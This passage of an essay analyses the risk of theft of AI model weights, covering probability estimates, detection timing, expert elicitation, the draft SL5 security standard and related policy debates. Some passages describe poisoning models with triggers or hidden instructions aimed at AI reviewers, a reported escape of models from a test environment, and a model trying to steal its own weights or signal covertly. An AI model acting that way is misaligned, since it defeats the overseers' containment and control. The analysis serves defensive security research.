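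### A yearly probability from two guesses

A more direct approach ignores the individual steps and asks how often attackers mount a serious campaign against the company, and how often such a campaign succeeds. If campaigns arrive at random times, at an average of λ per year, and each has a probability p of ending in theft, then

P(at least one theft in a year) = 1 − exp(−λp)

The product λp is the average number of successful campaigns per year, and exp(−λp) is the chance that there are none. The table shows the result for plausible values.

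| Serious campaigns per year (λ) | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% | 45% |
| 5 | 10% | 39% | 78% |

The answers run from 1 to 78 per cent, and public evidence can't narrow this range much. A state that can carry out 100 OC4 operations a year could produce a λ of 5 by directing five of them at a single company, but outsiders don't know whether any state does this. They know even less about p, which depends on details that companies keep secret and on intelligence services' secret tools.

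The formula also assumes that campaigns succeed or fail independently. In practice, a flaw that lets one campaign in will probably help the next. Suppose a company expects five campaigns a year and thinks its p is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.3. If it puts the average, 0.16, into the formula, it gets 55 per cent. It should instead run the formula for each value, which gives about 10 and 78 per cent, and average the results to get about 44 per cent. More important, the company's actual risk is either about 10 or about 78 per cent, and the average is far from both.

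The risk of theft at a single company may understate the risk to the public. If five companies hold similar models and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of theft per year, the chance that at least one model is stolen in a given year is 23 per cent.

### What can be inferred from no known theft?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two leaks that RAND counts evidently don't qualify as thefts. Statistics can show how strongly this record supports the conclusion that theft is rare.

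If thefts happen at an average rate of r per year and every theft becomes public, the chance of three years without one is exp(−3r). This falls to 5 per cent when r is about 1, so three years without a reported theft rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one theft per year. That is very weak reassurance, because at a rate of one per year the chance of at least one theft in any given year is 63 per cent.

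Most thefts might also go unnoticed. If d is the share that becomes known and t is the number of years, the upper bound is

r ≈ 3 / (d × t)

If only a quarter of thefts become known, three years without a known theft are compatible with up to four thefts a year. If only one in twenty becomes known, the bound is 20 a year. Pooling data from several companies helps somewhat. Five similar companies with three such years each provide 15 company-years, which lowers the bound to 0.2 thefts per company per year if every theft becomes known, or 0.8 if a quarter do.

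An upper bound is not a best guess. Someone who starts out thinking that theft rates of 0.05 and 1 per year are equally likely should favour the lower rate after three years with no known theft. If every theft is detected, the lower rate becomes about 95 per cent likely. If only a quarter of thefts become known, it becomes 67 per cent likely. The strength of this evidence depends largely on d, which is probably lowest for the states whose thefts would matter most.

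A recent break-in at Fireworks AI, a company whose customers train and run models on its platform, shows how the record can change. On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) dates the first public notice to 9 October, when the company had seen no sign that customers' models had leaked. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that a month after that notice, Fireworks confirmed that intruders had accessed some customers' unfinished model weights. The first notice may have been accurate when Fireworks published it, because the attackers reached its development machines through a cloud provider later, on 24 October.

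The weights did not belong to a frontier developer's closed model, and an unfinished copy may not be usable, so it is debatable whether the incident counts as a theft of weights. The attackers were also unusually easy to notice. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes them as a well-known criminal group motivated by money. Such criminals resell stolen access to models, which can cost the victim $100,000 in a day. A spy who copied the same files would not run up charges that could alert the victim.

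Forecasts have a similar problem with detection. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people together gave a 7 per cent chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the "swarm" in a July 2026 incident at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had taken OpenAI weights. They were estimating the chance of confirmation, which is easier to score than theft. If only a quarter of such thefts would come to light in time, 7 per cent would imply a 28 per cent chance of theft.

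### Catching the thief in time

Some parts of p are easier to estimate than the whole. Nuclear facilities face a comparable problem. No fence or vault stops a determined thief forever, so their security engineers treat barriers as a way to gain time, and calculate the chance that an alarm goes off early enough for guards to arrive before the thief finishes. A later alarm may help find the thief, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

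For model weights, the outgoing data cap plays the part of the vault. An earlier section required detection and response to take less time than the theft, as if the detection time were a fixed number. In fact it varies. If discovery is equally likely at every moment and takes D days on average, and the response takes R days, then the chance of stopping a theft that lasts T days is

P(stopped) = 1 − exp(−(T − R) / D)

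as long as T is greater than R. Suppose that D is five days and the response is immediate. The company catches a ten-day theft about 86 per cent of the time, but a one-day theft only 18 per cent of the time. If the response takes a full day, the ten-day figure drops slightly, to 83 per cent, while the one-day thief always gets away.

An average detection time of five days may be optimistic, since CISA's red team went unnoticed for about five months. If detection took that long on average, a company would catch a ten-day theft only about 6 per cent of the time. Moving terabytes should attract more attention than reading email, so 6 per cent may be too low for weight theft, but companies have published no data that would settle this.

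Brown and colleagues use the same idea to show why compression matters. They assume a 0.1 per cent chance of detection per day, so a theft that takes T days has a 0.999^T chance of success. In their text-only example, stealing the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days and has about a 0.25 per cent chance of success. Compressing the model 32-fold cuts the time to 188 days and raises the chance to about 83 per cent. These results depend heavily on the assumed detection rate, which the paper calls "highly situational". At 1 per cent per day, the compressed theft would succeed only 15 per cent of the time.

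Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they hold the daily chance of detection constant however much data the thief sends. This simplification affects the choice of defence. Suppose instead that the daily chance rises with the k-th power of the thief's speed. Doubling the speed halves the duration, so it multiplies the expected number of detections by 2^(k−1). When k is 1, speed makes no difference. When k is 2, doubling the speed doubles the expected number of detections, so the thief should go slowly. When k is 0, as in the paper, the thief should go as fast as the cap allows, and the cap provides most of the protection. A company could estimate k by having a red team move dummy files out at different speeds and recording how long each transfer goes unnoticed.

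### Methods from business risk

Many companies already estimate cyber risk with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that Jack Jones developed in the early 2000s and that the industry body The Open Group now publishes as a standard. FAIR multiplies the frequency of losses by their size. The frequency depends on how often attackers act and how often they succeed, which correspond to λ and p. Analysts enter a range for each quantity, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges to estimate how the results are distributed.

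FAIR requires analysts to state their assumptions, and it works reasonably well for frequent events such as fraud, because a company can check last year's estimate against last year's losses. Weight theft has no such record to check against, and the simulation can hide how little the analysts know. For example, the earlier table gives ranges of 0.5 to 5 for λ and 0.02 to 0.3 for p. If the simulation treats all values within each range as equally likely, the median yearly chance of theft is about 30 per cent. Giving equal weight to each doubling is just as defensible given what the analysts know, but it lowers the median to about 12 per cent.

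Another common method estimates what an attack would cost and assumes that attackers stay away if the price is too high. RAND warns against using it for states. For example, a state that already has a tool for breaking into the Chrome browser can reuse it for almost nothing, even if buying or developing one would cost $500,000. The price of a new tool is therefore a poor guide to whether that state will attack.

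Attack graphs are more specific. They show the steps an attacker could take to reach the weights, with a branch at each choice. If every step on a path has to succeed, the path's probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. If either of two independent routes, A and B, would be enough, the probability that at least one succeeds is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

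Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, considered attack trees, a simpler version of these diagrams. They rejected the method because no single network can represent a whole class of targets, data on specific networks are sparse, and experts would have to supply an unmanageable number of estimates. A company that draws a graph of its own systems avoids the first problem but still lacks data. Small errors in the estimate for each step also compound along a path. If each of 14 steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole attack has a 23 per cent chance, but at 80 per cent per step it has only a 4 per cent chance. Such a graph is more useful for finding a server that appears on every path than for calculating a probability.

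### Asking experts

Where records are missing, analysts usually rely on expert judgement. Murray and colleagues made one of the most thorough attempts to apply it to cyber attacks that use AI. They built nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by OC5 actors, and described each by the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. They calculated the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of completing up to 14 standard stages, such as gaining initial access and moving data out.

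For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. They estimated how much AI systems of different abilities would help attackers. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. Then they discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated everything again. Each expert made about 50 estimates per round for this single scenario.

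The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Experts whose estimates were far from everyone else's should arguably have been less confident and given wider ranges, but they did not do so reliably. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. A company that asked nine people about λ and p could expect similar problems, especially with λ, which is the kind of unbounded quantity on which the experts disagreed most.

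Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts in the other eight scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the model with human experts, its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The resulting estimates of total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

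In OC5 espionage, the scenario closest to the theft of weights, expected harm oddly fell when the attackers used the best AI systems of 2025. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would cause friction for such skilled attackers. They also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes. Some of the fall may be real, but the method can't separate a real effect from the artefact created by the change in ranges. Researchers can't check the result with an experiment either, because they can't get OC5 attackers to carry out espionage with and without AI.

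Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and recommend using the results only for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues had experts rank areas of work by importance and by cost-effectiveness, without attaching probabilities. Rankings are easier to give than probabilities and harder to misread, but they depend on the question. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first for importance but didn't make the top six for cost-effectiveness, where specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second. Several authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses and that RAND asked its reviewers to consider. An estimate of λ from a security company, or of p from the developer itself, deserves the same scrutiny.

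### The case against quantified security

*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, a 2009 survey by Vilhelm Verendel, reviewed attempts from 1981 to 2008 to measure security in numbers. Researchers had borrowed techniques from economics, computer science and reliability theory, but Verendel found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear", because it was uncertain whether they correctly described the security of systems in use.

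That criticism applies strongly to weight theft. People learn whether to trust a method by comparing its predictions with what happens. A weather forecaster who says "20 per cent" hundreds of times can check whether it rained on about a fifth of those days. A company that estimates a 5 per cent yearly chance of theft would need decades of unchanged conditions and reliable detection to run the same check, but its attackers, defences and models change every few months.

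Verendel adds in *Some Problems in Quantified Security* that people don't always handle numbers rationally, so even a valid estimate could lead to bad decisions. Managers may trust a precise-looking figure more than they should. They may also choose assumptions that produce the figure they want. For example, a team that has to report a risk below 10 per cent can do so by reducing its assumed λ from 2 to 1, which nearly halves the estimate but leaves the actual risk unchanged.

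A reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* objects that Verendel set too high a standard by asking whether numbers can "correctly" represent security. Numbers can't correctly represent a person's health either, but doctors still find it useful to measure blood pressure. By the same reasoning, it is useful to measure how long a red team stays inside a network before anyone notices, even though this doesn't capture security as a whole.

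The usual alternative to rough numbers is rough words, which are also imprecise, but less obviously so. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic breaks the expected harm from misaligned models into products of several terms and rates most of the terms with phrases such as "low" and "somewhat low". Readers can follow the structure of the argument, but they can't calculate a result from those ratings. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that predictions with words like "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong, so people learn less from them. Two experts may also both call a theft "unlikely" without ever realising that one means 2 per cent and the other 30 per cent.

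Murray and colleagues also point out that aviation and nuclear power needed decades to develop their quantitative methods, though those industries had visible accidents to learn from.

Verendel's objection therefore holds against a headline figure such as "our yearly risk is 4 per cent", but it is weaker against calculations whose conclusions stay the same for all plausible inputs.

### Where rough numbers still help

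One such calculation compares investments. Suppose a company expects two serious campaigns a year, and each has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the weights. The theft then takes two days, as in the earlier example of a compressed 2 TB file behind a cap of 100 GB a day. For simplicity, the company responds as soon as it detects the theft. The table shows what three improvements would achieve under two assumptions about detection.

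| Improvement | Yearly chance of theft if detection takes 5 days on average | If detection takes 50 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 44% |
| Halve the chance of reaching the weights | 18% | 25% |
| Halve the average detection time | 24% | 43% |
| Cut the cap to 20 GB a day | 8% | 39% |

None of these percentages is very reliable, but the ranking of the improvements is more so. The number of campaigns doesn't affect the ranking, because λ multiplies every option equally (unless an improvement also deters attackers). The company can therefore choose between these investments without knowing how many states are trying to steal its weights.

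The detection time does change the answer. At five days, the tighter cap is clearly the best choice. At 50 days, the company should first make the weights harder to reach, since a ten-day theft would still usually go unnoticed. Varying one input at a time to see which ones affect the decision is called sensitivity analysis. Here it suggests running timed drills before paying for anything else, because they would measure the detection time, the one number the choice depends on.

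Rough numbers can also reveal claims that testing alone could not support. If a company expects two serious campaigns a year and wants to keep the yearly chance of theft below 1 per cent, at least 99.5 per cent of campaigns have to fail. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, the company would need to run about 600 full-scale simulated campaigns without a single success. No company can run that many, so the company would need an assurance case to support the claim.

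Showing that the risk is high takes far fewer tests than showing that it is low, because a state can do whatever a small team can. If small red teams, without help from the company, stole a decoy weights file in five of ten exercises, their true success rate is very probably above 22 per cent, and a state's should be at least as high. With even one serious campaign a year, the yearly chance of theft would be about 20 per cent or more.

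## Can weights be protected from the most capable states?

A company that can't calculate its risk of theft can still try to build defences that would stop the most capable attackers. The most detailed plan is the draft SL5 standard of March 2026. It assumes an OC5 attack, meaning one with about 1,000 experts, years of work, a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started in March 2025. About 100 people from AI companies, data centres and government contribute to its technical work. The group wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, though it doesn't expect them to follow SL5 rules all the time. This first version therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff.

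The main use case for the SL5 network is a company close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more for internal research than as a product. Because the network is air-gapped, the company couldn't also sell access to that model over the internet.

### How the SL5 design would work

A researcher who wants to try a new way of fine-tuning a protected model would work in a Red Zone, a secure area built to the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with shielding against radio signals and normally no windows. People enter through two interlocking doors, with sensors to stop anyone slipping in behind someone else. Phones, cameras, microphones and all wireless devices stay outside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes, or 15 if the staff have locked the sensitive material away.

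The computers in the Red Zone are on an offline network, and the weights are kept deeper inside it, in the Weight Enclaves, where hardware caps outgoing data. The researcher can write and test code on the wider network but can't program interactively inside an enclave. Code must pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it touches the weights, and the chips run only signed code. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves stay outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges.

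The machines that process the weights are in shielded racks, which cut radio emissions by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power. Outside the Red Zone, cables from an enclave run through hardened conduits with alarms, even if the data is encrypted.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Operations on the weights also need two approvals, at least one from a top-level custodian. Everyone fills in a background questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company interviews both the candidates for the two highest levels and their references. It repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months, most often for the top level. As people move up the levels, they also have to report foreign contacts and travel plans, and eventually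 accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

The company also controls what enters. It extends its security requirements to its suppliers' subcontractors, examines critical parts with techniques such as X-rays, and tests a sample of new chips to check that they reject unsigned code. Outside data stays in a physically separate area until automated screening clears it, and people review anything suspicious.

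If all this works, a remote hacker has no connection to attack. A state would have to use a person, component or piece of data that the company brings inside, or tap the links between the company's sites.

### What the draft leaves open

The first big open question is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. An employer can check criminal records and call references, but it can't search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant's old friend works for a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need classified contracts or new legal powers, and are unsure how much employee monitoring is practical under California and Illinois law.

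Hostile data may be harder to deal with. An attacker can plant text that teaches a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger, or hide instructions in code to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. According to the draft, even the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Human review can't easily make up for this. If a training set has 10 trillion tokens and the detector flags one in 10,000, people would have a billion tokens to review, and one person reading 100,000 a day would need about 40 working years. The draft allows companies to review only a sample, which gives an attacker a fair chance of getting something through.

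The design lets staff in San Francisco use the SL5 network from a secure office far from the data centre, but it is not settled whether long-distance links are safe enough. If they aren't, training across sites could be ruled out, and those staff may have to move to the data centre.

The company's own security chief would certify that the buildings meet the standard. A less prominent question in the draft is whether this self-certification provides much assurance.

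### The sceptics' case

Even if the SL5 design contains no mistakes, sceptics can point out that a state can keep trying for years and needs to succeed only once, and that its target is a file that thousands of chips use all day. In the online discussion that defined "state-proof" security, one participant with a background in formal security work thought that no measure except not creating the model would give even an 80 per cent chance of preventing theft for two years by a government that made it one of its very highest priorities.

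The same participant doubted that companies would ever adopt the full measures. In their experience, organisations ask what a certain level of security requires, reject the answer as too disruptive, then install something much weaker and call it equivalent. This prediction is plausible, because a company under commercial pressure could easily approve one exception to its air gap, then another, and still describe the network as isolated.

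Policy researcher Miles Brundage's essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, disagrees with the sceptics but states their case well. A company can't accept security measures that halve its research speed or annoy its researchers so much that they leave for a competitor. Many key employees aren't US citizens, so requiring security clearances could destroy the lead that the clearances were supposed to protect. There are also discouraging precedents. Iran took serious steps to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but Israel and the United States still sabotaged it with the Stuxnet malware. That operation reportedly cost around $1 billion, the same as the largest budget in RAND's scale.

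Stuxnet is strong evidence that a state can get a program into a well-guarded site. It is weaker evidence about theft, because the attackers had to bring in a small program, not carry out terabytes of data. A closer precedent is the Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design, according to Thiergart's talk *Security* (May 2025). But those documents would take up a tiny fraction of the space of a frontier model.

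### Why weights are a good target for protection

Brundage bases the opposing case on that difference in size. Weights are large, and almost nobody, including most of the company's own researchers, needs to handle them directly. A company can therefore let people use a model in many ways while making the file very hard to move. It could allow only certain kinds of queries and answers through the data centre's cables, cap their daily volume, and have several people watch anyone who goes near the chips. Brundage would apply the strictest version of these protections to only a few models and have well-funded penetration testers attack it repeatedly.

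Brundage points to nuclear weapons and the root keys of certificate authorities as evidence that strong security can coexist with regular use. Neither comparison is perfect. A root key can stay inside a hardware security module, but nobody has built an equivalent for a frontier model. Nuclear weapons have to be ready for use, but they don't have to respond to millions of users as a deployed model does.

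The nuclear comparison is more useful if it includes nuclear secrets. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, while nobody is known to have stolen a finished weapon. Like a weapon design, weights can be copied without anything going missing, but like a bomb, they are too big for one person to carry out in their head. The SL5 design is meant to take full advantage of their size.

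Brundage also sets a more modest goal than perfect secrecy, which is to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. By that standard, a defence that forces a state to spend $1 billion on a theft has largely worked if the model would cost $500 million to train. But a government without enough advanced chips or skilled engineers can't train the model instead, and a government in a hurry may pay extra to steal it and save a year.

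### Starting before the need is certain

Even if SL5 is possible, it may come too late. The SL5 Task Force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The draft standard cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, the first year of the Task Force's target. A company can add monitoring software in a few weeks, but new security features in chips take years. Supporters of an early effort therefore want to start on the slow parts now, even though nobody knows exactly when companies will need them.

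Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two-to-three-year national programme coordinated by the White House. Government agencies would start with small pilot data centres that can run models but not train them from scratch. They would use these to test the security technology and train staff, and could also move models there in an emergency if they turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale facilities would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help run them, much as contractors run the US national laboratories.

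The emergency shelter is a clever way to deal with uncertain timing, but moving the weights to a more secure building wouldn't help if a state had already copied them during training.

Nevo argues that companies won't do enough by themselves, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and lose ground to competitors if they alone invest heavily in security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He accepts that competition can push standards down but thinks it can also push them up. New recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice are asked to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in it.

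This probably works better for published policies than for weight security. A recruit can read a company's safety policy but can't see whether its egress limit works. Some of the strictest measures, such as leaving phones outside and never entering a room alone, might also make a company less attractive to recruits. Nevo's argument seems stronger on this question.

Early work could be wasted if AI hardware changes or if rival countries build equally good models themselves. Thiergart answers the second concern by arguing that rivals of similar strength would have more reason to sabotage each other's research, and that a delay of days or weeks at the critical moment might be impossible to make up. Many of the buildings, chips and vetting procedures that protect weights would also protect against sabotage, which is a reason to put them in place but doesn't make weight theft more important.

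### Planning for a successful theft

People who expect prevention to fail may prefer to spend more on limiting the damage. For example, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that a stolen model's advice on making a virus is harder to use. Developers could leave particularly dangerous material out of the training data, because a thief can't extract knowledge that the model never learned. Restrictions on chip sales could limit how many copies of a stolen model a foreign government can run.

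The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't depend on where the model came from. DNA screening works equally well against a stolen model, a rival's own model or one that somebody published. It also doesn't require a company to block every attempted theft for years.

Planning for theft works better for some harms than for others. Screening DNA orders does little against a state that uses a stolen model to speed up its own AI research or cyber operations. Chip restrictions don't prevent an individual dangerous project, which might need only modest hardware. Companies may also be reluctant to plan seriously for theft, since they would have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

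A government can try both to prevent theft and to limit the damage afterwards, but the two approaches compete for money and attention. The case for prevention is strongest where the damage would be hardest to limit, such as when the stolen model could greatly accelerate a hostile state's AI research.

### How much would it slow research?

Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation typical of American secret programmes, in which each person knows only a small part of the work, would reduce AI companies' productivity far too much. Persuading leading engineers to move to a data centre in the desert would also be very hard. The SL5 design is meant to reduce these problems by keeping most research outside the enclaves and connecting distant offices, but nobody has tested how much slower the work would be.

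A rough calculation shows how much slowing might be acceptable. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its foreign rivals, a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and the chance of theft is 40 per cent per year. The company would then lose an average of 2.4 months of its lead per year to theft. Measures that prevented every theft would be justified by the lead they protected alone if they slowed research by less than 20 per cent. If they halved the speed of research, the company would lose six months of progress per year, as much as it would lose if theft were certain.

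The calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which would justify a larger slowdown. But no real security measures prevent every theft, and stealing the weights doesn't give a thief the skill to build the next model. The answer also depends on who the rivals are. If the rival is another American company, the more careful of the two loses its lead by slowing down, unless both accept the same rules.

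Anthropic recently made a small sacrifice of this kind. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve both the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more powerful models to projects that include alignment. No security incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

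In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimates a much smaller effect. In his group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but if it is even roughly right, a company can postpone a training run for security without giving up much progress.

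Six weeks is enough to remove unnecessary access, improve monitoring and fix known weaknesses, but not to build a Red Zone or wait for a new chip. The delay therefore shows that a leading company will trade some speed for weight security, but not that it would accept the much larger disruption of SL5.

### What companies can't do without governments

An SL5 company needs some resources that belong to governments. The best network encryption devices, which the NSA certifies, are available only to government bodies and their contractors. According to Nevo, the US government has also kept some of its technology for tamper-resistant hardware to itself. Its intelligence agencies know more than any company about how foreign services recruit people, and they can run tests that commercial testers can't. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to test important AI systems every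 quarter by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' logins.

Government vetting has its own difficulties. Thiergart says American clearance procedures are too slow for the AI industry, and they would exclude many foreign researchers. Nevo suggests adapting the law, as the United States has done for nuclear power plants, whose operators have special powers to screen employees. The government may also fail to keep the results secret. Brundage recalls that Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management. Such files would help a foreign intelligence service choose which employees to blackmail, and an AI company that collects similar questionnaires would become a target for the same reason.

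Governments can also make competitors slow down together. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants rules to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improve to match. Such rules would stop a careless company from overtaking a careful one in the same country, but they wouldn't bind foreign companies.

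Government-owned data centres are more contentious. They would give the strongest models the protection of a military site, but also give one government much more control over those models and concentrate several companies' weights in a few places. A government could avoid some of these risks by lending its testers and technology to companies instead of owning the data centres. Whether that would be enough for SL5 depends largely on the unsolved problem of vetting.

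### If the know-how leaks anyway

A spy who can't steal the weights may still learn how the company made them. RAND's later report covers this know-how, which it calls algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal it, including six that RAND's weight report didn't list, such as looking over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of people in conversation. Some of the most valuable ideas are short, and workshop participants said that even the core of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

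Protecting such ideas from a state would restrict people's lives much more than protecting a file. At the highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include travel restrictions, living quarters on site and a ban on remote work. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive research areas, which would be a serious handicap in a field where researchers often combine ideas from several. Few experts denied either the need for security or the drawbacks of these measures, but they disagreed about whether the ideas were worth it. Brundage suspects that most of them are not.

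Guarding the weights can still be worthwhile even if companies can't keep their techniques secret, because stolen techniques, unlike stolen weights, are useful only to a thief with the means to train a model. Better techniques have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. A rival two years behind in technique would therefore need about eight times as much computing power as the leading company to train an equally good model. Stealing the techniques would remove that disadvantage, but the rival would still need roughly as many chips as the leading company used.

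A low reported training cost can be misleading. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate of well over $500 million for the company's total spending on hardware. Good ideas reduced the cost of the model, but DeepSeek also needed expensive hardware to use them.

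Weight security is therefore most useful against a government that has too few chips to train its own frontier model, and less useful against one that has the chips and lacks only the know-how. It also protects some of the company's ideas, because a thief can work out certain techniques from the weights. A company can protect its weights and its ideas to different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of one that aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its ideas, which requires few changes to daily work.

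### Do AI-found flaws favour attackers?

AI tools can find software flaws for both attackers and defenders. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Whether this helps a thief or a defender depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly the defender fixes it. Nevo expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, because a company has to evaluate and approve new tools before using them on critical systems.

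Much of the public evidence from 2026 fits that expectation. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown flaw, and US officials linked the AI hacking tool Artex to breaches at several government agencies. In August, Anthropic judged that AI abilities were improving faster than defences. But these examples aren't a fair sample, because thefts prevented by fixing a flaw in time rarely make the news.

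Defenders face an unfavourable calculation if a state already has a large stockpile of zero-days. Suppose the state has K flaws, any one of which is enough to break in, and the company's AI tools find and fix each of them independently with probability f. The chance that at least one still works is

P(at least one flaw remains) = 1 − f^K

If AI tools find 90 per cent of flaws, an attacker who has two flaws has a 19 per cent chance of keeping at least one, and an attacker who has 50 is almost certain to keep at least one. If the tools find 99 per cent, the chances fall to 2 per cent and about 40 per cent respectively. Defenders therefore gain most from AI tools in small programs, which have fewer flaws to find. This favours the SL5 approach of running as little software as possible next to the weights over trying to clean up a company's whole codebase.

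The attacker and the defender may also use similar AI models, which tend to find the same flaws. The defender's fixes would then disable more of the attacker's stockpile than chance would suggest. But this overlap wouldn't affect hardware backdoors, and a company often can't fix a flaw in a chip without replacing the chip. An air gap makes an unfixed flaw harder to reach, but it also delays the fix, because every software update has to be tested and signed before it enters the enclave.

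### The model as an insider

The protected model may also try to steal its own weights. The draft standard leaves measures specific to this threat to later versions, but Thiergart and colleagues expect much of the protection against states to help here too. A limit on outgoing data works the same way against a spy or a model, and a model can't run new code in an enclave unless somebody signs it. The shielded racks might also help, since an advanced model could perhaps send a hidden message by varying the chips' radio emissions.

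Other protections designed for people don't work as well for models. Background checks and interviews with references make no sense for a model, and approval by two people is less reliable if both ask the same model whether a piece of code is safe. Using a second copy of the model to supervise the first may not help, because the copies have the same weights and may share a hidden goal or weakness.

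The problem grows as companies automate their research. A model that writes thousands of programs a day will produce more code than people can read carefully, and the company will be tempted to let other models review and sign it. Models, the suspected insiders, would then help decide which code runs next to their own weights. A company could keep people in charge of signing, but this would slow the automated research that SL5 is meant to protect.

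Thiergart does not think any system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely. She argues for strong containment anyway, because it could stop a model from copying itself out immediately and give researchers more time to find a better solution.
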